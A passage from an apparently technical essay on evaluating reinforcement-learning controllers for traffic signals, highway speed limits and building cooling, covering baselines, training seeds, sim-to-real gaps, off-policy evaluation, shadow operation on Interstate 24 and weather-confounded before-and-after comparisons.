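| Comparison | Fixed or time-of-day plan | Actuated | SCOOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alsaqabi, Kuwait | 46% | 34% | not tested |
| Kwesiga and colleagues, hypothetical junction | not tested | 11–32% by movement | not tested |
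| Yuan and colleagues, Suzhou | 18% | not tested | 3.9% |

Even the 3.9% difference is doubtful. Number-plate cameras measured SCOOT's delay in the field, but a model estimated the learned controller's. The model explained about 69% of the variation in observed delays, a respectable fit but too imprecise to establish a difference of six seconds in 150. The learned controller also did worse than SCOOT on three of the six groups of lanes.

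Researchers often use a traffic-signal rule called max-pressure as a baseline. For each signal phase, it takes the queue waiting to move and subtracts the queue on the road those vehicles would enter. It then gives green to the phase with the largest difference. Twelve cars waiting to enter a road with a queue of ten have a pressure of 2, while seven cars waiting to enter an empty road have a pressure of 7, so the seven go first. *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View* (2022) explains that the rule keeps queues bounded up to a certain traffic load without central coordination. *Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential* (2020) reports that earlier learned methods had not surpassed it.

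Researchers can easily weaken the max-pressure baseline by accident. *LightSim* (2026), which introduces a fast, simplified traffic simulator, reports one comparison in which max-pressure ranked first in both simulators tested. In another, with a minimum green of 5 seconds, its queue-based score was −24.6, worse than −13.9 for fixed-time control and −5.2 for a learned policy. Frequent switching probably caused the poor result. If each signal change requires 3 seconds of clearance, a junction loses 38% of its time with 5-second greens, compared with 9% with 30-second greens.

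The score also exaggerates differences in delay that no driver would notice. In that light traffic, average delay was zero for the learned policy, 0.67 seconds for fixed-time control and 1.09 seconds for max-pressure.

### Which junctions, and how much traffic

Ault and Sharon used RESCO to retest learned methods whose developers had reported the best results so far. One, MPLight, had reportedly improved travel times by up to 19.2% over the next best method, and another, FMA2C, had cut delay by up to 6% compared with a simple greedy rule. Ault and Sharon compared these two methods, which coordinate neighbouring junctions, with IDQN, in which each junction learns alone.

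FMA2C beat IDQN by 44% on a regular four-by-four grid like the one FMA2C's developers had used. But IDQN had less delay than both FMA2C and MPLight on all six tasks from Cologne and Ingolstadt. In the Cologne corridor, the average delay was 24 seconds with IDQN and 84 seconds with MPLight. Ault and Sharon suspect that MPLight does worse because it uses one set of network weights for every junction, which suits identical junctions better than irregular ones.

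The ranking is not final, because Ault helped design this version of IDQN and nobody tuned the methods for each task. But the reversal is large enough to show that results on regular grids are a poor guide to results on real street layouts.

Six tasks are still very few. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested RESCO's methods on 164 junctions modelled on Salt Lake City. They trained each learned method separately at every junction and computed an overall score:

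E = Σ pᵢsᵢ

Here sᵢ is the delay at junction i relative to an untuned fixed-time plan, so a score below 1 is an improvement. The weight pᵢ reflects how common that kind of junction is.

IPPO, a learned method, scored 0.84 on RESCO's single Ingolstadt junction, a 16% improvement, but 1.7 across the whole family. For example, a method that scored 0.84 at a fifth of junctions and 1.9 at the others would average 1.69. A tuned fixed-time plan and max-pressure both beat all four learned methods overall.

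Jayawardana and colleagues call the problem task underspecification. "Control a traffic signal" describes hundreds of problems, with different lanes, turns and volumes, and success on one is weak evidence of success on the rest. They warn readers not to treat the result as evidence against reinforcement learning itself, and that seems right. A city would see in simulation that a policy had failed at a particular junction, and could retrain it or keep the old plan there. But if engineers have to do this at many junctions, the city should count their time as part of the method's cost.

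Testing every junction requires many training runs, so Jayawardana and colleagues also tried grouping similar junctions and testing one from each group. The estimates were reasonably accurate when they tested about half the junctions, which would still mean 82 training runs per method here. They also recommend plotting the full distribution of scores, since an average can hide the junctions where a method fails.

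The amount of traffic matters as much as the layout. When cars arrive faster than the signals can serve them, the queue keeps growing, so a longer simulation can make any controller look worse. For example, if 1,000 cars an hour arrive at an approach whose signals can serve 900, the queue grows by 100 cars every hour. The average delay is 3.3 minutes over a one-hour run and 10 minutes over three hours.

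*Capacity Region Evaluation for Traffic Signal Control* (2026) first finds each controller's capacity region, the set of demand levels at which its queues stay bounded. At one simulated junction, a learned controller had a larger region than fixed-time control and shorter travel times at the demand levels both could serve.

Song and colleagues extended the method to their three-junction corridor. They varied demand separately on the main road and the side roads, and kept an unlimited queue outside each entrance so that cars unable to enter still counted. They had trained three controllers at a single demand level, 700 vehicles an hour on each approach, close to the most that max-pressure could handle. All three stayed stable over a substantially larger range of demand than max-pressure did.

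This is useful evidence because a controller that can handle more traffic may postpone gridlock, and an average over quiet hours would not show that benefit. But the corridor was very simple, with one lane in each direction and no turning traffic. In Suzhou, queues spilled back at peak hours, so traffic demand may have been outside one or both controllers' capacity regions during part of the comparison with SCOOT.

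### Too few training runs

A random seed determines the initial network weights and the exploratory actions during training, so two runs that differ only in their seed can produce a good policy and a useless one. Ault and Sharon therefore trained each method with five seeds. With five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the average is roughly the mean plus or minus 1.24 standard deviations.

Suppose five trained policies have average delays of 24, 25, 25, 26 and 40 seconds. The mean is 28 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20 to 36. The interval assumes that delays are normally distributed, which the failed 40-second run makes implausible, so a report should list all five values.

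Five runs can also miss failures altogether. If one training run in ten fails, the chance of seeing no failure in five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Evaluators often confuse training seeds with traffic seeds. Alsaqabi cites a standard deviation of only 0.07 seconds across five random seeds as confirmation that the Kuwait results are statistically reliable. The study's settings list those seeds as evaluation seeds, so the figure probably comes from testing one trained policy on five random versions of the same day's traffic. If so, it shows that the simulated day was long enough to average out chance, but not whether training would succeed again. Kwesiga and colleagues' ten runs per controller likewise measure variation in traffic.

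A city will install only one policy, so failures in other training runs may not matter. It can train twenty policies and keep the best, provided it then tests that policy on traffic that wasn't used to choose it. Otherwise, the selection will make the policy look better than it is. For example, if 50 saved versions of a policy all have a true average delay of 30 seconds, and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the best version will appear to have a delay of about 25.5 seconds.

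The main table of Ault and Sharon's RESCO results gives each method's delay in its best training episode, averaged over the five seeds. In one extreme case, MPLight's average delay in the Ingolstadt district reached its best value of 78 seconds at episode 64 but exceeded 200 seconds by the end of training. Ault and Sharon point this out, but a reader who copied only the 78-second figure into a procurement report would miss the later deterioration.

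### The sim-to-real gap

Even a careful simulated comparison can fail to predict how controllers perform on real streets. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) divides this sim-to-real gap into four parts: what the controller observes, how its actions take effect, how traffic responds, and what the city wants. The last is largely the problem of proxy rewards, and the other three are easiest to see at a single junction.

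Observation errors come from sensors. A simulator can report every car on an approach, while a real detector may cover only the last 20 metres before the stop line. If that stretch holds three cars, the policy receives the same reading whether three or 15 cars are waiting.

Action errors come from the signal hardware. Some signals count down before changing, so a requested green may begin 20 seconds late. A policy that decides every 10 seconds will have made two more requests before the first takes effect, and the queue it was responding to may have cleared by then.

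Real traffic responds differently from simulated traffic because simulated drivers don't behave exactly like real ones. Suppose cars cross the stop line every 2.0 seconds in the simulator but every 2.2 seconds on the street. A 30-second green then serves 15 cars in simulation and about 13.6 in reality. If 14 cars arrive per cycle, the queue clears in simulation but keeps growing on the street. A 10% error in one driver setting can therefore make an overloaded junction appear to have enough capacity. Alsaqabi left this setting at the simulator's default and lists it among the main uncertainties.

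Demand can also move outside the range used in training. Kwesiga and colleagues trained one policy on a single demand pattern and tested it on a very different one. The policy delayed eastbound through and left-turning traffic more than actuated control did. On a pattern closer to the training one, it did much better than actuated control for most movements.

To compare these problems, Al Rafi and colleagues trained policies in one environment and tested them in a modified one that represented the real world. They used ten road networks from five places and introduced one kind of mismatch at a time. Every kind made traffic worse. Delayed actions did the most damage, while restrictions on the order of signal phases were among the least harmful. Among sensor problems, a short detection zone typically hurt more than failed detectors. Losses were more closely related to congestion than to the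 number of junctions.

This method isolates causes in a way no field trial could, but it covers only mismatches the researchers thought to include. They left out pedestrians, for example. Each result in their comparison of networks comes from a single run, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any one network's figure.

### Narrowing the gap

The natural first remedy is to calibrate the simulator. Engineers collect traffic counts, speeds and signal records from the site. They set the simulated demand to reproduce the counts, then adjust how closely simulated drivers follow one another and how hard they accelerate until travel times and queues match those at the site. They then check the simulator against data from days they did not use for fitting.

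Vehicle counts alone are not enough, because a saturated approach that serves 600 cars an hour gives the same count whether five cars are queuing or fifty. iMOVE Australia's *AI Optimisation for Corridor Performance* (2026) combined counts and signal phases from SCATS with live speeds from the navigation company TomTom for a simulated copy of Melbourne's roads. Adding speeds can help distinguish short queues from long ones.

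A calibrated simulator matches the site under the existing controller and the conditions in which the data were collected. Al Rafi and colleagues first calibrated their two environments so that a policy gave similar travel times in both. They then changed the driver settings to published values for rain, snow and different vehicle loads, and performance fell again. A simulator fitted in June may therefore be wrong in January, and it may also be wrong about queues that never formed under the existing controller.

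Engineers can instead vary uncertain settings during training, a method called domain randomisation. Each training episode might use a different driver headway, sensor error or traffic pattern, so the policy cannot depend on any one value. Kwesiga and colleagues did a small version of this by training a second policy on three demand patterns. That policy took about 1,250 episodes to stabilise, compared with fewer than 500 for the policy trained on one pattern. The two policies performed about equally well on the pattern used to train both.

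The difference between the policies appeared on an unfamiliar traffic pattern, where the second policy beat actuated control on most movements but did slightly worse on two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour each. The test was easier for the second policy because the new pattern was closer to its training data. On Kwesiga and colleagues' scale, where zero means identical, the pattern differed by 0.35 from the nearest of the second policy's three training patterns and by 0.60 from the first policy's only one. The result supports training on varied traffic, but the study did not test patterns different enough to show where the benefit ends.

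The other main approach corrects the simulator with field data. Turnau, Da and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation*, build on an earlier method, plain grounded action transformation, which works as follows:

1. Engineers run a policy on the real system and record each state, action and next state.
2. They fit a forward model to those records. Given a state and an action, it predicts the next state on the real street.
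3. They fit an inverse model to simulator records. Given a state and a desired next state, it predicts which action would produce that change in the simulator.
4. Training continues in the simulator. Whenever the policy picks an action, the forward model predicts the real outcome, and the inverse model finds the simulator action that comes closest to it. The simulator carries out that substitute.

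Suppose a green light clears eight cars in the simulator but only six on a wet road. The correction selects a simulator action that clears about six, so the policy learns from a result closer to the wet-road one. But a signal has only a few phases, and sometimes none of them comes close. Neighbouring signals also affect the outcome, so Turnau and colleagues give each junction's models the states and actions of nearby junctions. They tested the method in simulated bad weather, again using a second simulation in place of real streets.

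Field data are slow and risky to collect. In Al Rafi and colleagues' tests, this correction used 100 episodes in the stand-in for the real world. If each episode lasted an hour, running that many at a real junction would take more than four days of continuous operation under a policy that engineers do not yet trust. Records from the existing controller are safer to use but cover only the actions it took.

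Al Rafi and colleagues tested 18 remedies. Delayed actions caused the most damage, but they were also the problem for which remedies recovered the most performance. The successful methods predicted what traffic would look like when the pending action took effect. They assumed a delay of 20 seconds and still helped when the true delay was as long as 60 seconds. For sensor errors, changed traffic behaviour and changed goals, no remedy worked everywhere. One that helped on one network could fail on another, and in some cases every remedy did worse than leaving the policy unchanged.

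Methods that estimated the missing information generally did better than randomisation. This is plausible because a policy trained for every possible sensor fault has to rely less on all its sensors, including the working ones. A city would therefore gain more from measuring the signal delay and detection range before training than from widening the range of random settings. It would also still need to test any published remedy on its own network.

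### Real savings, simulated baselines

Some field trials also use simulation. The new controller runs a real building, and a model estimates how much energy the old controller would have used. In *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house*, Pergantis, Priyadarshan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 trials of advanced heating and cooling control in homes. Eleven trials reported energy or cost savings. They grouped these by baseline and by the area controlled, then averaged the savings, giving longer trials more weight.

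| Baseline | Area controlled | Trials | Total days | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metered | Whole building | 4 | 257 | 15% |
| Simulated | Whole building | 4 | 51 | 26% |
| Metered | Individual rooms | 3 | 174 | 36% |

Among whole-building trials, reported savings were 1.7 times as high when the baseline was simulated. Pergantis and colleagues note that even the best building models often mispredict energy use by 15% or more, an error as large as the saving being estimated. Suppose a house uses 80 kilowatt-hours under the new controller, and a model predicts it would have used 100 under the old one, a saving of 20%. If that prediction is 10% too high, the house would have used about 91 under the old controller, and the true saving is 12%.

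The averages in the table match the results of the individual trials, but the 15% depends on an assumption about the longest trial in that group. In that 152-day trial, the reported saving was 9% of the whole household's energy costs. Pergantis and colleagues doubled this to 18%, assuming that heating and cooling made up half of the cost. Without the doubling, the group's average is about 9%, and the gap between metered and simulated baselines is even wider.

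The weighting matters less. A simple average of the same trials, with the doubling, gives 14% for metered baselines and 23% for simulated ones. The figure for individual rooms is less reliable because 156 of its 174 days came from one trial.

These groups also differ in climate, equipment and control method, and Pergantis and colleagues say the gap may reflect overestimation but that this needs a formal test. Only one of the 12 trials used reinforcement learning. It lasted five days and reported savings of 7% to 17% against a simulated baseline. The others used MPC, but an error in the baseline model would distort the savings in the same way for either kind of controller.

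An owner who receives this kind of savings estimate should ask how accurately the model predicted energy use under the old controller on days not used to fit it. If those predictions were typically 10% too high, a controller that saved nothing would appear to save about 9%.

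## Tests on recorded data and in shadow operation

A site's own records avoid many of the errors that a simulator introduces, but they were produced under the incumbent controller, and the evaluator wants to know how the learned policy would have performed. Off-policy evaluation methods use data recorded under one policy, called the logging policy, to estimate how another, called the target policy, would perform.

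### Three ways to score a policy from records

In direct modelling, the evaluator uses the records to fit a model that predicts the result of each action in each situation, then runs the target policy in it. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, write that such estimates vary relatively little from sample to sample but have a bias that is hard to measure. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018) points out that the model may also be fitted mainly to situations that don't matter for the target policy. For example, a model fitted mostly to mild days can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about hot days.

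Importance weighting needs no model of the system. It gives more weight to recorded actions that the target policy would take more often than the logging policy did:

ρ = π₁(a | s) ÷ π₀(a | s)

Here π₁(a | s) is the probability that the target policy takes action a in state s, and π₀(a | s) is the same probability for the logging policy. Over a run of H decisions the weights multiply, so, leaving out discounting,

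estimated value = average over recorded runs of [ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_H × total reward of the run].

Suppose a plant can supply water at 7 °C or 9 °C. In each interval, the recorded controller chose 7 °C with probability 0.8 and 9 °C with probability 0.2. The target policy always chooses 9 °C, so each 9 °C record gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 and each 7 °C record gets a weight of zero. If two of ten records are for 9 °C, with consumption of 88 and 96 kilowatt-hours, the target policy's estimated average consumption is (5 × 88 + 5 × 96) ÷ 10 = 92 kilowatt-hours per interval.

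That estimate is reasonable, but it depends on how many records happened to use 9 °C. If three of the ten had, again averaging 92, the estimate would be 3 × 5 × 92 ÷ 10 = 138. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records brings it back to 92. Jiang and Li note that this weighted version varies less but has a bias that disappears as records accumulate.

A doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. For a single decision,

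estimate = average over records of [m + ρ(r − r̂)],

where m is the model's prediction for the target policy's choice, r is the recorded result and r̂ is the model's prediction for the recorded action. Suppose the model wrongly predicts 100 kilowatt-hours at 9 °C. With two 9 °C records, the estimate is 100 + [5 × (88 − 100) + 5 × (96 − 100)] ÷ 10 = 92. With three, it is 100 + 3 × 5 × (92 − 100) ÷ 10 = 88. The unlucky sample now causes an error of 4 instead of 46. For longer runs, the evaluator applies the same correction at every step, working backwards from the last.

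The estimator is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it is accurate if either the model or the action probabilities are correct. Jiang and Li show that even a perfect model removes only the variance that comes from the recorded choice of actions, so variance from weather and demand remains. They also require separate records for training a policy and scoring it, so an evaluator with a year of data has to split it between the two.

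There is no agreed best method for estimating a controller's performance from recorded data. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that people often assume doubly robust methods are better, and that researchers have tested the methods under such different conditions that practitioners struggle to choose between them. Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *OPERA*, still found the choice unclear and proposed blending several estimates. For a city or plant owner, a sensible minimum is to ask for more than one estimate and be suspicious if they disagree.

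### Why ordinary logs are rarely enough

Importance weighting becomes impractical after relatively few decisions. Suppose the recorded controller chose between two actions at random every five minutes, with equal odds. A one-hour plan contains 12 choices, so on average only one recorded hour in 2¹² = 4,096 matches a given plan. A plant running all year would produce about two matching hours, each with a weight of 4,096.

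Scoring each step separately helps a little. Energy use in the first 15 minutes depends on only the first three choices, which match in one hour out of eight. Scoring the last five minutes still requires all 12 choices to match.

Many more recorded hours match the target policy if the two policies rarely differ. Suppose the recorded controller takes its usual action 95% of the time and the alternative 5% of the time. If the target policy departs from the usual action once in the hour, about one recorded hour in 35 matches it. Records can therefore be quite informative about a small change to a controller but almost useless for evaluating a completely new one.

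Most incumbent controllers are deterministic. They always take the same action in the same situation, so π₀ is zero for every alternative and the weight would require dividing by zero. Collecting more records from the same controller would not help. Neither would a doubly robust estimate, because with no records of the alternative to correct the model, the estimate is just the model's prediction.

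Operators sometimes override a controller or change its settings, which adds some variety to the records. But they usually do so for a reason that also affects the result, such as a heatwave or a broken pump. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) proves that varied records can still be inadequate when the recorded controller's choices depended on past events. Even when every hidden state appears often in the records, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with episode length. (A hidden state is a condition that the sensors don't report, such as heat stored in a building's walls.) In the paper's simulations, the difficulty disappeared when the researchers collected new episodes under the target policy, which at a real site would mean a live trial.

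An owner who expects to test new controllers later can prepare by randomising some decisions now. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows how to choose the action probabilities during data collection so that later estimates have the smallest error. It mainly covers online recommendation, but the trade-off is the same in a plant. Choosing 9 °C water 20% of the time instead of 5% yields four times as many usable records per month, but the plant also spends four times as long on a setting that may be worse. The software must save the probability of each action when it acts, as the production systems described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* do. That survey also includes a pricing simulation in which offline evaluation ranked policies in the wrong order because the log lacked the states those policies would visit.

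Off-policy estimates remain uncommon in infrastructure, even in projects that learn from recorded data. *A Fully Data-Driven Approach for Realistic Traffic Signal Control* (2023) used seven days of records from a 17-lane junction in Zhuzhou, China. The researchers built a simulator to match those records and ran an imitation of the existing signals in it to generate 100 days of training data. Because trying weak methods on the street could be risky, they compared the learned methods in the same simulator, so their results are not off-policy estimates.

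Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on records from a commercial data centre in China. They say such records have narrow coverage because conventional controllers produced them. To get evidence that the records could not provide, they tested the policy live on four of a room's cooling units, then six, then all of them.

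### A model with low error that ignored the settings

Luo and colleagues found that recorded data can be misleading when they trained their chiller-plant software. Their neural networks predicted the recorded power use well, but the predictions often stayed the same when the engineers changed the input settings. The old control rules had kept many settings constant, so the networks had learned to predict power from the plant's sensor readings alone.

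The usual error score did not reveal this because the setting accounts for so little of the variation in power use. Suppose power use has a standard deviation of 150 kilowatts, mostly due to weather and building load, and changes in the setting account for a standard deviation of 10 kilowatts. Ignoring the setting leaves only (10 ÷ 150)², or 0.4%, of the variance unexplained. If the setting never changed in the records, ignoring it adds no error. But when the controller compares possible settings for the next five minutes, the weather and load are the same for all of them, so the ranking depends entirely on the effect that the model failed to learn.

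The team therefore tested how the predictions responded to each setting:

1. Engineers listed relationships that a correct model should reproduce, and checked them against historical data under similar conditions. For example, at a cooling load of about 200 tons, two chillers used more power than one. At 800 tons, two used less. (A ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of cooling.)
2. For a recorded moment, they changed one setting and left every other input alone. One test moved a chilled-water target of 42 °F up and down by half a degree.
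3. They compared the predicted change with the expected one, divided the error by a typical size for that relationship, and averaged the results over a few dozen relationships.

Suppose engineers expect a change to a setting to save 10 kilowatts and the model predicts a saving of 2. Dividing the 8-kilowatt difference by a typical change of 10 kilowatts gives an error of 0.8. A model that ignores the setting predicts no saving, so its error is 1.0, however well it predicts total power. The average of these errors became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

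To fix the fault, Luo and colleagues cut the model's sensor inputs from 176 available readings to 50 and used different inputs for different groups of predictions. They accepted that this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. The model still failed to learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, so they trained it only on data from the learned controller's own experiments and discarded about ten times as much data collected under the old rules. They suspect that settings in the old data moved together too closely for the model to separate their effects.

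These sensitivity tests take little effort, and any project that controls equipment through a learned model should run similar ones. But engineers can only test relationships they already know, so the tests provide little evidence about a new strategy. The tests also change one setting at a time, while the controller chooses 12 together. Even if the model passes every test, the controller may not save any energy.

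The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers rarely connect a model's prediction accuracy to the energy it saves.

Luo and colleagues also regularly compared their software's decisions with those of the old rules. Several times they found that the software would have chosen the same action as the old rules if someone had not set one of its limits too tightly, a mistake that no error score would have revealed.

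### Shadow operation on Interstate 24

Shadow operation makes this kind of comparison on live data while the existing controller still runs the system. *LC-Opt* plans such a phase for data-centre cooling so that operators can verify performance without risk. Whether they can depends on what they want to measure.

The best-documented example is a variable speed limit system on Interstate 24 southeast of Nashville, Tennessee, where the road carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day. The system has 67 gantries, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound, spaced about half a mile apart over 17 miles. Each displays a speed limit that can change every 30 seconds. When traffic is slow ahead, drivers should pass signs showing 60, 50, 40 and then 30 mph before they reach the queue.

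*Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the learned controller, which uses the same policy at every gantry. The policy's inputs are traffic speed and occupancy (how much of the time vehicles cover the detection area) from two nearby radar sensors, plus the limit chosen for the next gantry downstream. It picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The controller sets the limits in order, starting with the gantry furthest downstream, so that they can step down towards a queue. The reward penalises high limits in congestion and encourages both a smooth step-down before a queue and high limits when the road is clear.

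The team trained the policy in TransModeler, a traffic simulator, on a seven-mile stretch with eight signs. They set simulated drivers' compliance with the limits at 5%. They then tested the policy on a simulated version of the full westbound route. According to the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025), the project originally planned to use field data instead of simulation, but construction delays kept the roadside equipment out of service until June 2023.

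A rule-based algorithm ran the signs first. The learned policy ran in shadow from 1 January 2024 and took control on 8 March 2024, with safety guards that could override it. Before each later release, the team ran the new version in shadow on live data for about a month. By December 2024, the team had put 16 software releases through its testing process, so an evaluator needs to record which version produced which result.

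### How far the road differed from the simulator

In *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also used live data to measure part of the sim-to-real gap. They took 1,000 observations from each of ten simulated runs and 1,000 from the westbound peak on each of ten real days. They compared every pair of samples by Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the observations in one sample would have to move to reproduce the other. For example, the distance between speeds of 30, 40 and 50 mph and speeds of 40, 50 and 60 mph is 10 mph.

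Traffic varied more across the real days than across the simulated runs, which were very similar to one another. The distances between real and simulated samples were larger than those within either group, so the policy was working with readings unlike those in its training. The team calls the policy robust to this mismatch because most of its decisions passed the safety guards unchanged. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence of robustness, since a speed limit can satisfy every operating rule and still come too late to warn drivers. The distances also cover only the policy's inputs, not how drivers respond to its speed limits.

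Response time is a more useful check. Zhang and colleagues labelled 546 unusual traffic jams between 1 January and 20 June 2024, a period that includes the shadow phase. On average, the learned policy responded less than a minute after a jam began, compared with 2.15 minutes for the rule-based algorithm. But a controller can respond quickly by showing low speed limits too often, so the evaluator also has to count false warnings.

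### Correct and false warnings

The team compared warnings from the learned controller, which was live, with those from the latest version of the rule-based algorithm, which ran in shadow. The comparison covered 6 to 10 am on 15 weekdays in June 2024. A separate system of 276 cameras recorded detailed traffic speeds along a 4.2-mile stretch of the road with seven westbound gantries.

From the camera data, the team calculated the path of an imaginary car entering each lane every 15 seconds. If the car's speed fell below 30 mph between two gantries, the first should have shown 30 as the car passed. Showing 40 counted as a miss. A warning was false if a gantry showed 30 but the car never slowed to 40 mph or less before the next one. The two rates have different denominators:

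correct-warning rate = correct warnings ÷ situations that needed a warning

false-warning rate = false warnings ÷ all warnings shown

The team also rescored the learned controller on radar data and replayed it with camera speeds as input.

| Controller | Speed data it received | Data used to score it | Correct warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
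| Rule-based | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned | Cameras, lanes averaged | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned | Cameras, lane by lane | Cameras | 96.1% | 1.6% |

The learned controller missed far fewer of the situations that needed a warning than the rule-based one did, 11.4% compared with 25.6%. The two probably gave false warnings about equally often, and the published overall rates may rank them in the wrong order. In each of the four lanes, the learned controller's false-warning rate was equal to or slightly higher than the rule-based one's. Simple averages of the lanes give 1.73% for the learned controller and 1.55% for the rule-based one, and the same calculation reproduces the published overall rates in the other three rows.

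Two other limitations make the exact size of the 14-percentage-point gap less certain, though they probably don't explain the gap. The comparison uses 50,400 log entries per controller, but these come from only seven gantries on 15 mornings, and one long jam can fill hundreds of entries. The metric also suits the learned controller, which was rewarded for stepping limits down before a queue, whereas the rule-based algorithm is mainly meant to display a limit close to the current traffic speed.

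The third row shows how much the scoring data matter. The learned controller appeared to give correct warnings 98.0% of the time when an approximate method scored it on the same coarse radar data that it used as input. The radar speeds are averages over 90 seconds and all lanes, from sensors about 0.3 miles apart, so a short wave of braking can disappear from the data. The controller then fails to warn, and the scoring method doesn't count the wave as a situation that needed a warning. Coarse data probably also inflate the false-warning rate, because a correct warning looks false when the radar misses the slowdown.

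An evaluator should therefore score a controller with sensors it does not use, even if they cover only part of the site. Here, the share of slowdowns the controller missed was more than five times as high when measured with four miles of cameras as when measured with the radar data.

The last two rows suggest that better sensors would remove about half or more of the remaining misses. But the team did not replay the old rule-based algorithm with camera data, so the results don't show how much it would have gained from the same upgrade.

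### Decisions without consequences

Shadow operation works fairly well for warnings because a queue usually forms whether or not a sign warns of it. Most controllers exist to change what happens next, and this is where shadow tests fail:

next state = f(current state, live controller's action, outside conditions)

The shadow controller's action does not appear in this equation. Suppose a shadow policy would give green to a side street where six cars are waiting, but the live controller keeps the main road green. A minute later ten cars are waiting, and the log records the policy requesting the side street again. If the policy had controlled the signal, its first request might have cleared the queue, and the second situation would not have occurred.

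The Interstate 24 comparison has a mild form of this problem. If drivers slow from 45 to 38 mph because a sign shows 30, a false warning becomes an acceptable one. Only the live controller can benefit from this, since no driver saw the rule-based algorithm's limits. The effect may be small if few drivers comply, but its size is unknown. The learned policy ran in shadow from January to early March 2024, so comparing the two controllers' warnings from those weeks would help show how much the result depends on which controller was live.

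A shadow log therefore cannot show how much travel time or energy a controller would save. An evaluator can feed the logged decisions into a model to estimate the savings, but that is direct modelling again, with the same hard-to-measure bias. The effect on crashes is even harder to estimate, because it also depends on whether drivers heed the warnings. The Tennessee Department of Transportation reports that the project's warnings were correct 88% of the time and that there were fewer crashes while the signs were active. The crash result comes from comparing the road before and after the signs were switched on.

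## Before-and-after comparisons and seasonal confounding

The crash result from Interstate 24 comes from a before-and-after comparison, the most common field design. An operator measures a site under the existing controller, installs the new one, measures again and reports the difference. This is cheap because it needs only one site and the "before" data usually exist already. But the difference also includes the effects of everything else that changed between the two periods.

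### A cool month that looks like a saving

Suppose a cooling plant's daily energy use under its old controller depends on the mean outdoor temperature T in °C:

energy = 1,000 + 50 × (T − 18) kilowatt-hours a day

The old controller runs for a month that averages 28 °C. The new controller, which uses 5% less energy than the old one at any temperature, then runs for a month that averages 25 °C.

old controller at 28 °C: 1,000 + 50 × 10 = 1,500

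old controller at 25 °C: 1,000 + 50 × 7 = 1,350

new controller at 25 °C: 1,350 × 0.95 = 1,282.5

Daily use falls from 1,500 to 1,282.5 kilowatt-hours, or 14.5%, almost three times the true saving of 5%. Cooler weather accounts for 150 kilowatt-hours of the drop and the controller for 67.5. If the cooler month had come first, daily use would have risen from 1,350 to 1,425 kilowatt-hours, and the same controller would have appeared to increase use by 5.6%.

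Traffic also varies by season, and holidays can change it from one day to the next. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* studies delay on 5.6 kilometres of Interstate 24.

The 2026 study found 2,107 vehicle-hours of delay over eight congested days, or about 263 a day, and almost none on two holidays. If two of the ten days in an "after" period were holidays like these, and none of the "before" days were, average delay would fall by about 20% under any controller. School holidays also reduce delay, but more gradually and for longer, so a signal trial that starts in June will benefit from lighter school traffic.

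Other changes do not reverse with the seasons. Traffic grows, roadworks start or finish, and a new tenant fills two floors of an office. Engineers also often repair broken sensors and valves before switching on a learned controller, because it needs them to work. Those repairs would have helped the old controller as well, so the remedy is to finish them before collecting the "before" data.

### Why the worst sites improve anyway

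Cities tend to try new controllers where recent performance has been poor, which creates a bias called regression to the mean. If a city has 100 identical junctions that each average ten crashes a year, chance alone will give some of them 15 or more in a given year and others five. The ten worst will have had about 16 crashes each. If the city picks those ten, they will average ten again the following year, a fall of more than a third, even if it does nothing.

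The bias is smaller where crash counts are larger. The Tennessee Department of Transportation describes the Interstate 24 corridor as the state's most congested highway, with one of the highest crash rates, so selection could have played some part. But the corridor has about 500 crashes a year in the analysis discussed below, and a count that size typically varies by only 4% or 5% by chance.

An evaluator can avoid most of this bias by choosing the sites from one year's data and using a different year as the "before" period. In the example, the ten chosen junctions would then average ten crashes both before and after.

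### Adjusting for the weather

Energy engineers handle the plant's problem with a standard procedure called measurement and verification. The most widely used version is the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP). *Development and application of a machine learning supported methodology* (Gallagher, Leahy and colleagues, 2018) summarises its four options. Options A and B meter the affected equipment, Option C meters the whole building, and Option D uses a calibrated simulation when no baseline data exist.

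Option C of the IPMVP, which estimates savings from whole-site meter data, suits savings above about 10% of a site's total energy use. If cooling accounts for 40% of a building's energy use, a learned controller that cuts cooling energy by 5% saves only 2% of the total. The building's owner should therefore meter the cooling plant separately.

Gondian and Thiery (2026), in *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings*, describe how the adjustment works under Option C. The evaluator fits a model of daily energy use to the baseline period, commonly

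energy = b + h × max(0, T_h − T) + c × max(0, T − T_c).

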